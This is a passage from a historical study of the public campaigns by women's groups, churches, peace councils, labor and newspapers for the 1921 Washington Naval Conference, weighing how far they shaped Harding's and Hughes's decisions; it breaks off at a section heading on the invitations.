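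This answer was more useful than the one of 6 April because it contained a condition that Harding could meet. On 2 July he signed a resolution ending the war, and on 8 July he sounded out the other powers. The women may not have changed his mind. Between the two answers he had told Congress that he would work with other nations on reducing arms, so the second answer may have described a timetable he already had. The Senate's unanimous vote in May also came between his promise and his action. But the visits got him to give a public reason for delay, which made further delay harder to defend once that reason no longer applied.

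### Support for the conference, and its limits

After Harding called the conference, most women's groups thanked him and kept pressing for disarmament. The National Women's Trade Union League planned a worldwide demonstration for the opening and telegraphed organized working women in 48 other nations. The demonstration's stated purpose, quoted in *Disarmament Demonstration by Women*, was "to strengthen the governments in their desire to disarm". Harding put women on an advisory committee to the American delegation.

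The Women's International League wanted much more than the conference could offer. At its congress in Vienna in July, it cabled congratulations to Harding and asked its national sections to lobby their governments. Its *Manifesto on Disarmament* (1921) calls universal total disarmament "the only sure guarantee of international peace", but welcomes an agreed reduction as a beginning. The manifesto's figure for Japan's arms spending in 1920–21, 250 million yen, is less reliable. It looks like the army's share alone, since the navy had about twice that amount the next year.

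The American section of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom had only 1,860 members in October, each paying a dollar a year, according to the League's *Bulletin* (1921). It moved its headquarters to Washington for the conference and joined the National Council for Limitation of Armaments, a new clearing house for sympathetic organizations. Its executive board asked that the proceedings be public and that the victors disarm as far as they had made Germany disarm. It also endorsed a Japanese proposal to remove fortifications in the Pacific, part of which was included in the final treaty.

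Harding would send Congress his recommendations for the next year's army and navy spending in early December, while the foreign delegates were still in Washington. The board told its members to send him telegrams, letters and petitions for a "radical reduction", and to keep telling their senators and representatives how closely constituents were watching the votes. It expected the appropriations debate to influence the conference.

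Larger organizations asked for less. On 11 November the National Council of Women's *Resolutions by the Delegates of the Biennial Session* (1921) thanked Harding on behalf of "ten million organized women" and urged a substantial reduction in arms. It also called on the powers to suspend naval construction until they reached an agreement. The council, like the joint committee, got its figure by adding up the members of affiliated organizations, and most of those women had probably never expressed a view on naval arms.

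Some women considered even a substantial reduction in arms a compromise with war. In August, American and Canadian pacifists meeting at Niagara, Ontario, founded the Women's Peace Union, which demanded immediate disarmament by every nation. The union refused to bargain over partial measures, which put it outside the argument over ratios and tonnage. From 1923 it campaigned for a constitutional amendment to outlaw war.

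The Daughters of the American Revolution, a patriotic society for women descended from supporters of the Revolution, lent the conference its Memorial Continental Hall but distrusted the disarmament campaign. Its president general, Anne Rogers Minor, warned members that organizations planning "nation-wide demonstrations" might confuse the issues with ill-considered pressure. In *A Message From the President General* (1921), she expected "a great deal of sentimentality" from people who demanded peace and disarmament without considering the facts.

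Minor's main argument was that "peace must come before disarmament", because no country would give up arms while a neighbor threatened it. Harding had told the women much the same in April, while Borah argued the reverse. But Minor was not an isolationist, and she wanted America to join an association of nations against war, which Borah would have opposed. *Pacifism vs. Patriotism in Women's Organizations in the 1920s* (LoCasto and Sklar, 1998) finds that the society at first attacked pacifism in general terms and turned on individual peace leaders by the middle of the decade. In 1921 the dispute was still mostly about how to achieve peace.

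### The march of 11 December

The Women's International League held a mass meeting at Washington's Masonic Temple on Sunday 11 December, the day after the conference heard the terms of the Four-Power Treaty on the Pacific. Addams presided, and more than 1,000 men and women attended. Kelley proposed exchanging the $10 billion Europe owed America for $10 billion worth of disarmament. The meeting also called for famine relief in Russia, an end to chemical warfare, easier terms for Austria's debt and an amnesty for political offenders in the United States.

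Afterward about 500 women took the banners from the walls and marched past the White House to the Pan American Building, where the conference's committees met. Addams, who had recently been ill, led them with a banner reading "Thou Shalt Not Kill", according to The Washington Herald's *Parade of 500 Women Climax of Peace Plea* (1921). The marchers carried torches left over from a postponed pageant, and other banners demanding "complete universal disarmament" and not one dollar for war.

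Hughes had offered to scrap American battleships a month before the march, so the march cannot explain the offer. Reporters disagreed about the march's purpose. *Mass Meeting Demands All Nations in Alliance (1921)* describes it as a protest against the four-power agreement, provoked by resolutions condemning any alliance that left nations out. The Washington Herald instead reports a resolution calling for all nations to take part in future conferences, with a statement that it implied no criticism of the current one. That resolution had caused some discussion, and the organizers may have softened the wording while many marchers remained angry. Addams thought scrapping warships was a good beginning, though she was "not at all certain" about the treaty. She wanted it studied carefully before anyone signed, but the four governments signed it two days later.

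## What churches and peace societies did

Churches could reach people who would never have gone to a meeting about warships, because their members already gathered every Sunday. The peace societies had no such audience, and in the spring of 1921 they were still working separately on overlapping programs. Both did some of their work before President Harding sounded out the other powers on 8 July, and only that work can help explain why he called the conference. They did more of their work afterward, when people were asking what the conference would achieve.

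### Resolutions, sermons and a congress

In April 1921 the Quakers' yearly meeting in Philadelphia appealed to Christians throughout the country to press Harding and his cabinet for a conference on limiting armaments. The Witness (1921), an Episcopal weekly, reported that the Quakers also wanted Congress to postpone considering military and naval appropriations. That request was closer to the proposal that the House defeated on 28 April than to the Borah amendment.

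Larger denominations asked for less. The Southern Baptist Convention's *Resolution On Peace* is undated, but it refers to a conference as still only proposed. It endorses the movement toward disarmament without mentioning any ships, sums of money or countries, and the Baptists resolved to send copies to the President and the Secretary of State. The Episcopal diocese of Newark also passed a resolution for disarmament at its convention in May. Its bishop, Edwin Lines, told the delegates that he rejected the teaching that clergy should keep silent on political questions, which suggests that some churchgoers accepted it.

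The Federal Council of Churches, the main cooperative body of American Protestant denominations, encouraged statements of this kind. It did not govern the denominations, so it sent out material and asked ministers to use it. According to *A Warless World* (1922), an article by the New York correspondent of the Melbourne Age, the council began early in 1921 to draw the churches' attention to the cost of war. The correspondent adds that campaigns in some states resembled political ones, and that petitions "by the thousands" reached the White House.

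Twenty-nine denominations agreed that their clergy should speak about disarmament on Sunday 5 June and hold special prayers for peace. The two senior officers of the Episcopal Church, Daniel Tuttle and Thomas Gailor, asked their bishops and clergy to take part. They noted that General Tasker Bliss, a former Army chief of staff, had urged the churches to act, which must have helped ministers who were afraid of sounding like pacifists. But The Witness printed their request in its issue of 4 June, the day before the sermons. Any Episcopal minister who first learned of Disarmament Sunday from the paper had very little time to prepare. The number of denominations that agreed is therefore a poor guide to how many congregations heard a sermon.

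A Protestant peace organization, the World Alliance for International Friendship Through the Churches, planned a Congress on Reduction of Armaments in Chicago for 17–19 May. Because the congress was also the alliance's annual meeting, only one of the eight sessions listed in the *Announcement of Congress on Reduction of Armaments, April 1921* was about reducing armaments, although Jane Addams was to speak on American naval policy in the Pacific at another. The remaining sessions were to cover subjects such as Mexico and Christian unity. The organizers intended to invite Jews, Roman Catholics and a representative of labor as well as the Protestant denominations.

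The announcement also quoted well-known supporters, who did not all want the same thing. William Howard Taft, the former president, favored "reduction and limitation" by the leading naval powers. General John Pershing, who had commanded the American army in France, thought that no nation could reduce its arms unless all did. Joseph Kenworthy, the British member of Parliament who would soon question Lloyd George about the Senate's vote, wanted every navy to sink all its warships at an agreed hour, with a religious ceremony. Officers would receive generous pensions, which they would lose if they agitated for more ships.

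### The clergy petition of June 1921

Around 22 June a committee took Harding a petition signed by 20,503 Protestant, Catholic and Jewish clergymen, who said the time was ripe for a disarmament conference. Harding replied that he favored the principle but could not move quickly, and that America's steps would depend on other governments' attitudes. The Star (Christchurch) printed the cable in *Harding and Disarmament* (1921), beside a report in which the New York Tribune's Washington correspondent said flatly that Harding would not call a conference until Britain, Japan and America had a thorough understanding or a definite agreement.

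In April, Harding had told the women's deputations that he was waiting because the United States was still legally at war. His new reason was easier to test because he could ask other governments what they thought, which he did about two weeks later. Lloyd George had already said that Britain was anxious for a move toward disarmament, so Harding may have been close to acting when the clergy arrived. The petition also came four weeks after the Senate's unanimous vote and a week before the House voted. It could have affected the House vote, but by then the Republican leaders were already looking for a text their members could support.

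Its main strength was uniting clergy of three faiths, so politicians could not easily dismiss it as the work of pacifists or of Protestants who had supported the League of Nations.

The share of the clergy who signed is harder to judge. The Age's correspondent wrote that there were 250,000 Protestant clergymen, which would make 20,503 signatures about 8 percent. Nance (1971), in *The political role of religious pacifism during the inter-war years*, describes the 53,000 ministers in a 1931 survey as about half the Protestant clergy. That implies a total of about 106,000, of which the signatures would be 19 percent. Both totals leave out Catholic priests and rabbis, who could also sign, so the true share was lower on either count.

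The figures for churches conflict too. A November 1921 letter from the Federal Council refers to "150,00" churches, presumably meaning 150,000. Time magazine reported in about 1923 that the council had called on 125,000 congregations with 20 million adult members, while the Age's correspondent credited it with 25 million adherents. The membership figures may be compatible, since adherents could include children. But the correspondent was wrong to say that the council contained every Protestant church in the United States and Canada. The World Alliance's list of its member bodies does not include the Southern Baptists, and it includes the Episcopalians only through two commissions.

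Sidney Gulick, who ran the Federal Council's international work, advised church members in *The Christian Crusade for a Warless World* (1922) that even thousands of signatures on a petition had little influence on congressmen, who knew how easily an enthusiast could collect them and how little most signers understood. He recommended well-informed personal letters or, better still, a visit to the congressman when he was at home. His criticism applies less to the clergy's petition than to most others, because its signers were local leaders and a committee delivered it in person. Still, signing it took a minister much less effort than persuading his congregation to write to Congress.

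### The churches' campaign for the conference

The Federal Council's best-documented work came after Harding decided to hold the conference. It sent clergymen a 16-page appeal, probably the pamphlet catalogued as *Church and a warless world* (1921), and asked them to hold a week of special meetings beginning on Sunday 6 November. The appeal suggested topics, including "The Staggering Burdens of a Warring World", the causes of large armaments and the problems before the conference. A minister with no knowledge of naval affairs could plan the week without doing his own research.

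In a statement that The Witness printed on 5 November, Gulick described the response as "already country wide", even though the council's call had not yet circulated widely. He reported that churches were mobilizing across Massachusetts, Pennsylvania, Ohio and California, and he named 21 cities where church committees had plans under way. Four of the cities were in Ohio, and only Atlanta was in the former Confederacy. The campaign was apparently much stronger in the North, or at least Gulick had heard much more from there.

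The same issue printed a prayer "For a Warless World". Worshippers were to give thanks for people working toward "a far-reaching reduction in armament", confess that they had been too content to rely on force, and pray for the peaceful settlement of every international dispute. They could say the prayer without taking a position on battleship ratios or the League. Gulick also met church representatives from China, Japan, France, Switzerland and Italy in New York to discuss how their churches could pray and work for limiting armaments. On Armistice Day, 11 November, churches were to join in the two minutes of silent prayer that Harding had requested.

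The next day, Hughes presented the American plan. Within a week the Federal Council was using his speech to raise money. In *John Huston Finley to Jane Addams, November 17, 1921*, Finley, an educator associated with the New York Times, wrote on the council's letterhead that the "nation-wide insistent demand of the people" had made Hughes's policy possible. He asked Addams to contribute toward the $50,000 the council needed for pamphlets, study courses, church discussions and press publicity, which would continue until Congress acted. Finley had a reason to credit the public, since he was asking for money to organize it, and he gave no evidence of how the demand had influenced Hughes.

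The creed came later still, on 16 December, five weeks after the conference opened. That is when the council's executive committee adopted it, according to the catalog entry for *A declaration of ideals and policy looking toward a warless world* (1921), although The Age's correspondent describes it among the council's efforts to win support for the conference. It had ten articles, each beginning "We believe". The seventh supported a permanent association of all nations for peace, and the ninth called for "a sweeping reduction of armaments by all nations". Others called for equal justice for all races and the use of international courts. Borah could have accepted the ninth article, but the seventh described something very like the League he had spent two years opposing.

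During the conference, the Federal Council arranged for letters and telegrams to "be showered upon" Harding and the American delegates. The Age's correspondent claims that church opinion brought about a "revision of purpose" more than once, but does not identify any decision that changed. It cannot have been the offer to scrap the battleships, since Hughes announced that on the first day. The letters may have strengthened the delegates' resolve to finish the negotiations, or affected smaller questions, but this cannot be checked from the correspondent's account.

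In February 1922 the council sent churches a four-page summary of the treaties and asked them to urge the Senate to ratify "heartily and promptly". The National Catholic Welfare Council, which represented the Catholic bishops, sent out a letter saying that the results as a whole had worked for peace. The United Synagogue of America, an association of Conservative Jewish congregations, prayed for the Senate's consent. These groups were now endorsing signed agreements that senators could debate clause by clause, rather than a general hope for less armament.

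In his book, published later that year, Gulick wrote that the sense of international responsibility so evident during the conference "has subsided". Many people now thought they could leave foreign policy to the administration and Congress. He also warned pastors against preaching too often on a warless world, because one eminent minister had done so until his congregation became tired and dissatisfied.

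### Frederick Libby and the single objective

Marabell finds that by the spring of 1921 there were dozens of peace societies, as well as groups like the YMCA and parent-teacher associations for which peace was a secondary concern. These groups acted independently and wasted money duplicating each other's work. For example, the World Alliance's invitation list for Chicago included the American Peace Society, the New York Peace Society, the Pennsylvania Peace Society and the Pennsylvania Arbitration and Peace Society, along with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and several organizations that favored a league of nations.

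The groups also disagreed about how to prevent war. They were still divided over military sanctions, and the pacifist Kirby Page wanted a Department of Peace in the cabinet. A merger would have required them to settle these disagreements, but they could still cooperate on a narrower demand that avoided the disputed issues.

Frederick Libby was well suited to organize this. He was a Congregational minister from Maine who had taught at Phillips Exeter Academy, a New Hampshire boarding school, until alumni objected to his pacifism during World War I. In 1918 he went to France with the American Friends Service Committee, the Quakers' relief organization, and he later became a Quaker himself. He traced his pacifism partly to finding bodies that had been overlooked on a French battlefield. In the winter of 1920–21 he gave speeches on limiting arms, but complained that the Quaker Speakers Bureau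 mostly sent him to people who already agreed. He wanted to speak to opponents and to people who favored peace but had done nothing about it.

On 22 June 1921 several Philadelphia Quaker leaders met with Libby and formed the ten-member Friends Disarmament Council. It was meant to coordinate Quaker work on disarmament without replacing existing peace committees, and its founders hoped it would lead to a larger clearing house that included farmers, labor, women's clubs and churches. The council chose disarmament as its only objective, and in August Albert Linton, a member, wrote that speakers should leave out "the broad question of peace" except where it affected disarmament.

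This choice was sensible because most people could understand how warships were connected to war and taxes without first forming an opinion on sanctions or a world court. It also let the council benefit from the attention Borah was already attracting. But a group with one objective can lose its purpose when governments act on it, and after the conference Libby worried about keeping his larger organization together.

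The American Friends Service Committee objected to the new council because it was political. The committee had a short but firm tradition of keeping its relief workers out of politics, and most of the council's members also belonged to the committee. Libby replied that the two should be separate because the council would do no relief work and would be politically active in Washington from the start. He argued that people planning a political campaign should not have to make decisions hurried by "the unrelated specific problem of feeding children". The committee accepted this on the understanding that the council would only promote and organize support for disarmament.

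Marabell argues that the council helped build support for a conference before Harding called one, and he dates its work from the spring. But by his own account, the Quakers founded it four weeks after the Senate's vote and only a week before the House's. Libby and his colleagues had certainly been speaking earlier, but their council had almost no time to influence Congress.

### The National Council for Limitation of Armaments

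Harding's announcement gave Libby a deadline. Harold Evans, a member of the Service Committee, approached Christina Merriman, the executive secretary of the Foreign Policy Association, who knew people in many kinds of civic groups. She sent invitations in the association's name, and 31 men and women met at the Shoreham Hotel in Washington on 8 September.

This meeting and two that soon followed produced the National Council for Limitation of Armaments, a clearing house for 17 organizations. SNAC's *National Council for Prevention of War (U.S.)* (2016), an archival record, calls all 17 "peace organizations", but Libby remembered a much more varied group that included farm and women's organizations, the three main religious groups, teachers, parents and two labor unions. Most had been founded for other purposes, so their support showed that demand for disarmament had spread beyond the peace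 movement, but also meant that peace would usually come second to their own work.

Each organization had a representative on the council, and an executive board directed it, with Libby as executive secretary. He opened an office two blocks from the conference site and across the street from the State, War and Navy departments. Florence Brewer Boeckel, a former editor of the Suffragist, came in to offer her help and became the council's chief publicist. The council sent members pamphlets, posters and a regular bulletin with suggestions for local work, such as pressing newspaper editors to cover disarmament, asking libraries to set aside a shelf of books on it, and persuading schools to give prizes for essays. Libby hoped this would lead to "a great outpouring of the people" in the week before the conference.

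Once the conference began, the council's most useful activity was a series of 41 forums that Laura Puffer Morgan organized at its headquarters. Most of the conference's sessions were closed to the public, so the forums let people hear the latest news, sometimes from the delegates. The council also sent a weekly bulletin to members outside Washington. By mid-1922 the bulletin had a circulation of nearly 10,000, a substantial number of active supporters but a tiny fraction of the people the council's member organizations claimed to represent.

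The National Council was founded only nine weeks before Hughes's speech and played no part in the decision to call the conference. Allen Kuusisto, in a 1950 dissertation that Marabell discusses, judged that its influence on the conference was probably small and that the Federal Council of Churches deserved the "lion's share" of the credit. Marabell thinks this undervalues Libby's earlier work and his success in getting so many groups to act together. Kuusisto has the better case on reach, at least, because the Federal Council could write to ministers in well over 100,000 churches.

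### Labor, farmers and Gompers's General Committee

Samuel Gompers, the president of the American Federation of Labor, organized a separate campaign. In *Samuel Gompers to Central Labor Union, September 10, 1921*, he asked the federation's city bodies to hold parades on Armistice Day, which he expected to be the opening day of the conference. Each parade would end in a mass meeting, and every meeting would adopt the same address to the delegates. Each city body was to appoint a committee of ten, with a chairman and three members each for the parade, the meeting and the recruitment of other organizations. Gompers enclosed printed invitation cards and a newspaper announcement with blanks for the local names. According to a report in the New Zealand press, he also cabled labor leaders in Britain, France, Italy and Japan to ask whether they could hold similar demonstrations.

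Gompers wanted churches, women's clubs and farm organizations to take part, but told his unions to "put the bars up absolutely against pacifist organizations". The federation had supported the war, and he insisted that disarmament and pacifism were different. A week later, in *Samuel Gompers to Jane Addams, September 17, 1921*, he asked Addams to have her organization join the demonstrations. This is hard to reconcile with his instructions, since she led the Women's International League and had opposed the war. Perhaps he wanted a well-known ally and was willing to overlook her views, or his office was sending the same invitation to every national group it could think of.

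Gompers also invited 150 people to a conference in Washington on 18 and 19 October, where they organized the General Committee on the Limitation of Armament. Its membership was broader than that of any peace society. The committee's *Declaration and Membership* listed John L. Lewis of the United Mine Workers, Rabbi Stephen Wise, the Catholic social reformer John Ryan, Gulick, Carrie Chapman Catt and the philosopher John Dewey. It also listed business leaders, including the president of the New York Life Insurance Company, and a representative of the American Legion, the veterans' organization. It did not list Addams or Libby.

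Farm groups played a smaller part. Charles Lyman, secretary of the National Board of Farm Organizations, and Charles Holman of the National Milk Producers' Federation joined the General Committee, and farm organizations attended Libby's founding meeting. Their involvement shows that farm officers were sympathetic, but not that many farmers campaigned.

The General Committee's declaration opposed disarmament by the United States alone and denied that large armies and navies were the chief cause of war, which it attributed to economic needs, greed, fear and old wrongs. It also warned that poison gas might destroy civilization in the next war and that no disarmament agreement could protect against it.

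After Hughes made his proposal, the committee changed its emphasis. *Bulletin No. 1* (1921), dated 26 November, approved of scrapping battleships but devoted most of its space to American membership in a permanent international organization. William Short, the committee's executive secretary, held the same post in the League to Enforce Peace, so this aim probably predated the conference, which gave it a new audience. The committee hoped to bring together Democrats who had supported Wilson's League and Republicans who had expected Harding to create some other association. However, union members who had marched for smaller navies did not necessarily support either plan.

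### How far leaders spoke for their members

Churches, unions and peace councils all made their support look larger by counting people they had not asked. The General Committee described itself as an association of individuals, so its members could not commit the organizations they led, but in its declaration it still claimed to speak for "the millions of men and women in the United States". Its members included the presidents of the machinists' union and the federation's Metal Trades Department. Some of the workers in their trades built warships and might lose their jobs under an agreement to stop building. Gulick acknowledged this difficulty when he wrote that thousands of mechanics and other workmen depended on war industries for their living.

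Nance finds that ministers, church conferences and boards sometimes held more liberal views on war than their congregations. His most precise evidence covers only ministers and comes from Kirby Page's 1931 survey, a decade after the Washington conference. Page surveyed 53,000 ministers, and over 19,000 replied. Of these, 10,427 rejected war absolutely, which was more than half of those who replied but only a fifth of those surveyed. Ministers with strong views may have been more likely to reply.

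In 1921 ministers and their congregations probably differed less over a conference than over the creed's demand for a permanent association of nations, because the League had divided voters only a year before. A churchgoer could pray for a conference, and even write to a senator about it, without becoming a pacifist or accepting a smaller navy than Japan's.

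## What newspapers did

A single newspaper could put the case for a conference before several hundred thousand people in one morning, while churches relied on thousands of ministers to pass on their message. The New York World made that case in the winter of 1920–21 and later claimed to have brought about the Washington conference. Other newspapers wanted a stronger navy, and many that cheered the opening of the conference disagreed about submarines a month later.

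### The New York World's campaign

Joseph Pulitzer had bought the World in 1883, and his sons now ran it. It leaned Democratic and had supported Wilson and the League of Nations. *The New York World*, a critical profile in The Nation from late 1922, puts the paper's circulation at 382,087, about 36,000 more than in 1918.

The New York World claimed credit for the conference in *A Word About The World*, a promotional booklet from 1922. It said that its campaign "first gave voice to the cry" for an end to competition in battleships, and that the powers met in Washington because of the conviction the campaign had aroused. In the same booklet, the World called itself the most courageous publication in the country.

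The World's campaign probably did not come first. Borah introduced his resolution on 14 December 1920, and The Harvard Crimson's *Practical Disarmament* (1920) endorsed it two days later. A New Zealand editorial, the Daily News' *Disarmament Problems* (1921), traces the World's campaign to a public argument between Navy Secretary Daniels and Lord Northcliffe, the British newspaper owner, over which navies might combine against the United States. The New Zealand Herald (1920) printed a reply dated 21 December in which Northcliffe again denied that any such combination was possible. The argument was already under way by then, so the campaign's start date is uncertain, but it was most likely in the second half of December.

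The claim that the World led the American press has better support. On 1 January The Spectator (1921), a London weekly with no stake in the World's reputation, ranked it "foremost among American newspapers in advocating a naval agreement". The Star (Christchurch), in a cable of 15 January, identified it as the paper "conducting a disarmament campaign".

The booklet does not name the person who ran the campaign. The most likely candidates were Ralph Pulitzer, who headed the company, Frank Cobb, who had long written for and edited the editorial page, and Herbert Bayard Swope. According to Time's *Death of a Reporter*, Swope had invented the title of executive editor for himself in 1920 and was famous for charming information out of powerful people. The campaign depended on getting well-known people to make statements, which suggests that Swope had a large part in it. The booklet's biographies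 of the three men do not mention the campaign.

The most valuable statement came from Harding, two months before he took office. He told the World that the nations with the largest armaments "must take the lead" and that he had never wanted the United States to enter a naval race. He also wanted a navy large enough to protect American shipping and coasts, and he did not mention Borah's resolution or promise a conference. The World also obtained a statement from Edward Millen, an Australian senator visiting London, who favored a naval holiday but thought an agreement would be hard to reach. He suggested that the most useful step for now was to create a healthy public sentiment, which would sooner or later lead governments to make proposals.

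In *Jane Addams to the Editor of the New York World* (1921), Addams congratulated the newspaper and argued that many nearly bankrupt nations had to choose between feeding a million undernourished children and keeping up large military forces. She wanted people to make full use of such "moments of revulsion against war."

Other papers could reprint these statements without joining the campaign. The New Orleans States carried Addams's letter in a special dispatch from New York, and The Spectator printed Harding's message in full. By early March his words had also reached at least two New Zealand newspapers. One was The Dominion, whose *Navies and World Welfare* (1921) dismissed his remarks as "pious hopes" and preferred those of Herbert Hoover, the incoming commerce secretary, who had called spending on battleships an inconceivable folly while masses of people were starving.

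The World's campaign brought Borah's resolution publicity from outside his party, and the resolution gave the campaign a proposal that Congress could vote on. Neither the booklet nor these contemporary reports mention any cooperation between the World and Borah. An alliance would have been unusual, because they had been on opposite sides over the League.

The cable of 15 January also reported that the House Committee on Foreign Affairs had unanimously approved a resolution asking the President to call a disarmament conference. But the House votes in April showed that the World's publicity had not settled the matter.

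The Nation doubted that the World could move the public by itself. On 5 December 1920, shortly before the disarmament campaign, Cobb had filled the editorial page with an argument that the American system of government was obsolete. The Nation found that the editorial attracted surprisingly little attention, and blamed the World for not following it up. Disarmament had much better prospects, since it already had a sponsor in the Senate and appealed to taxpayers. The World's best claim to influence is that it made the subject prominent in January, before the Women's Committee for World Disarmament existed and when the churches were only beginning their work.

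### Newspapers that opposed limits

*Reporting the Battle for Peace* (Raza, 2022), an undergraduate thesis at Columbia University, examines how American newspapers and magazines covered the conference. The sample consists mainly of major East Coast publications, along with the Chicago Tribune, the Los Angeles Times, four prominent Black newspapers and a Communist weekly. Raza concentrates on the opening in November 1921 and the submarine debates of December and January. The study therefore shows well how the press was divided during the conference, but not how it was divided in the spring of 1921, when Harding was deciding whether to call one.

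William Randolph Hearst owned the most widely read papers on the nationalist side. In December 1921 his New York American printed a "Defensive Programme for the United States" at the top of nearly every editorial page. The programme called for enough submarines to prevent any invasion and treated foreign objections as evidence of a plan to attack. Hearst distrusted Britain above all, and he still resented Hughes for beating him in the 1906 election for governor of New York. In the late 1920s the Virginia Quarterly Review was still complaining that Hearst's papers were campaigning against naval limitation.

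The Army and Navy Journal, a weekly for officers, was more cautious, accepting limitation in principle but objecting to calling the meeting a disarmament conference. As Congress prepared to debate the next year's naval spending, the Journal's editors came to believe that pacifists and foreign governments had misled the public. In January 1922 they attacked the National Council for Limitation of Armaments, Frederick Libby's clearing house, and demanded to know who was paying for "oceans of propaganda and misinformation". Several newspapers in midsize Midwestern cities in turn accused the Journal of militarism.

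People who did not want more ships also criticized the conference. The Toiler, the Communist weekly, called the American plan "an attack of astounding kindness" and said its real purpose was to secure imperial control of China and Siberia. It was the only paper in Raza's sample to mention that scrapping warships would put shipyard workers out of work. Herbert Seligmann, the publicity director of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, described the conference in two Black newspapers as a way for colonial powers to divide up the people they exploited. A cartoon in the Chicago Defender, *A Real Job for the Conference*, showed a Black man pleading while a lyncher walked happily by.

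### The first session in the press

These critics were exceptions in the first days of the conference. Hughes's proposal on 12 November to scrap battleships surprised almost everybody in the hall, and reporters of both political leanings praised it. The generally Democratic New York Times, the Republican-leaning New York Herald and the Baltimore Sun all compared it to a bombshell. So many writers used the comparison that the magazine The Independent complained about it.

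Reporters mostly treated the speech as a triumph of American plainness over European secrecy. The Chicago Tribune's Arthur Henning admired its "American shirt sleeve diplomacy". Members of Congress, seated at the front, cheered and shouted for the foreign delegates to reply. The journalist Ida Tarbell, whose articles were published as *Peacemakers—Blessed and Otherwise* (1922), thought they behaved as if they were at a ball game, calling for the French premier, Aristide Briand, as they might have called for Babe Ruth.

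The papers agreed less than they seemed to, since they could praise the same speech for opposite reasons. The Kansas City Post considered it a victory for Woodrow Wilson's ideals, while Henning contrasted Congress's enthusiasm with its long fight over Wilson's League. The Independent welcomed the scrapping of battleships, partly because it thought aircraft had made them obsolete, and it criticized Hughes for not proposing limits on aircraft.

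The administration had planned the speech as a spectacle to win over the public at home and abroad, so the coverage partly reflects how well it staged the event. After the second open session, Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, was disturbed that reporters had read things into the British and Japanese speeches that he knew were not there.

### How Hughes dealt with reporters

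Harding owned a newspaper, and both he and Hughes wanted to avoid Wilson's mistake of keeping the press at a distance during the Paris peace conference. In Paris, a limited number of reporters had followed the main sessions from an adjacent room, most of them standing. In Washington, seven of the 59 official sessions were open to large numbers of reporters, and the press soon received transcripts of the other large meetings. This was an improvement, but delegates did much of their bargaining in small private groups.

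After the conference, a group of reporters gave Hughes a pair of scissors, a reference to the Gordian knot. He wrote in reply that his hardest task had been "to maintain the proper contact" with public opinion. Telling reporters too little would arouse suspicion, and telling them too much would give away secrets.

E. B. Johns, the Army and Navy Journal's Washington correspondent, complained that Hughes gave most reporters only a dry summary when something major happened, while foreign delegations held press conferences every day. Johns was hostile, and he ignored the publicity that Hughes and Roosevelt had been planning since September. By February the Journal was calmer, and it argued more convincingly that reporters had to write a story every day, often without much technical knowledge, and naturally used material from whoever would talk to them.

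The American delegates also paid attention to what they believed the public would accept. In his diary, Roosevelt gave this as the reason for the structure of the Four-Power Treaty and for rejecting a British request to adjust the tonnage ratio. Raza cites both entries. They record only one official's explanation, but they are better evidence of influence than any editorial because they come from inside the delegation and concern particular decisions.

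### Britain's appeal to abolish the submarine

On 22 December the British delegates formally proposed abolishing submarines on humanitarian grounds. They knew that the other four naval powers were against them but hoped that the American public would put pressure on the American delegation. German submarines had nearly forced Britain out of the war, and their attacks on merchant ships had outraged Americans.

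France, Italy and Japan objected at once. Hughes, whose own plan would have let the United States and Britain keep 90,000 tons of submarines each, first avoided the question. He then read out a statement by the 21-member advisory committee, which Harding had appointed to represent the public, in favor of keeping submarines.

Newspapers were much more divided than in November. The New York Herald and Constance Drexel of Philadelphia's Public Ledger supported abolishing submarines, and Carrie Chapman Catt called the submarine "hell born" in The Woman Citizen. The Washington Post and the Hearst press saw the proposal as a way to strengthen the British navy at everyone else's expense. Henry Woodhouse, a forger and convicted murderer, claimed in the New York American that Britain secretly wanted to convert its submarines to mine the seabed. The Chicago Tribune presented abolition as a noble idea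 that could not succeed and urged readers to trust the delegates.

The advisory committee received 37,376 letters supporting abolition in the first half of December and 365,203 in the next thirteen days, an increase of about elevenfold in the daily rate. Libby's National Council had asked people to write, and Catt had repeated the request in her magazine on 17 December. The surge shows that the peace organizations could produce a great deal of mail quickly, but not that hundreds of thousands of people had changed their minds in two weeks.

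Only 23,305 letters in those thirteen days opposed abolition, and the committee's bulletin described opinion as almost unanimous. But in about half a million others, the writers asked the committee to leave the question to the delegates. The committee also counted demands for total disarmament as support for abolition, and it counted letters with two requests twice. Even an accurate count would have represented only people who chose to write.

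Drexel found a more serious problem with the committee's claim to speak for the public. She reported on 24 December that its members had voted to keep submarines before they began collecting opinions. Raza confirms this from the committee's records, which show that the vote took place on 1 December, before any letters about submarines had arrived. Libby argued that the committee should reconsider in light of the mail, but it did not. No other paper in Raza's sample picked up Drexel's story.

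The British had asked for an open session to make their case. According to research that Raza cites, Hughes refused because he feared the effect at home. The British therefore lacked the setting that had served Hughes so well in November. Their case was also harder to make, since he had offered to scrap American ships, while they were asking other countries to give up a weapon that threatened Britain most. The letter writers had no upcoming vote in which to punish the delegation.

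On 28 December the delegates also gave up on limiting submarine tonnage, after France rejected Hughes's compromise and insisted on at least 90,000 tons. Most papers blamed the French. Some attributed France's position to wounded pride or even a national psychosis, and only a few, chiefly the New York Times, explained that Briand might have lost office if he had given way. Hearst praised France and claimed in a signed front-page editorial that British bankers controlled the American government. Raza finds that the papers showed much less interest in why Hughes had refused to support abolishing submarines.

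### Newspapers as evidence of public opinion

Nobody conducted representative opinion polls in 1921, so politicians relied heavily on newspapers to judge public opinion, as historians have since. Newspapers are good evidence of which arguments were circulating and when. They also show what officials were likely to read, which matters because Harding and Hughes responded to the opinion they could see. When papers with different owners and party loyalties praised the same speech, a senator had reason to think that opposing it would be unpopular.

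Newspapers are a poor guide to how many people held a view or how strongly they held it, and even their reports of meetings can conflict. On 12 December, leaders of women's organizations met two of the four women on the advisory committee. Drexel wrote that the leaders almost unanimously asked the advisers to reconsider their position on submarines, while Ellen Foster Stone of the Public Ledger wrote that only some argued for abolishing submarines. Drexel favored abolition herself, which may have influenced her account.

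Readers also bought newspapers for reasons other than the editorials, and they could ignore what the editorials advised. The Nation observed that New York City voters overwhelmingly elected and reelected candidates whom the World and every other reputable paper had opposed.

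## How the administration took charge of the demand

On 8 July 1921, nine days after the House accepted the Borah amendment, Hughes cabled the American embassies in London, Paris, Rome and Tokyo to find out whether each government would accept an invitation to Washington to discuss limiting armament. Congress had asked for a conference, but its request could not bind Harding on whom to invite, what to discuss, whom to send or what to offer. He and Hughes decided these questions over the next four months and departed from Borah's plan on almost every point.

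### The invitations

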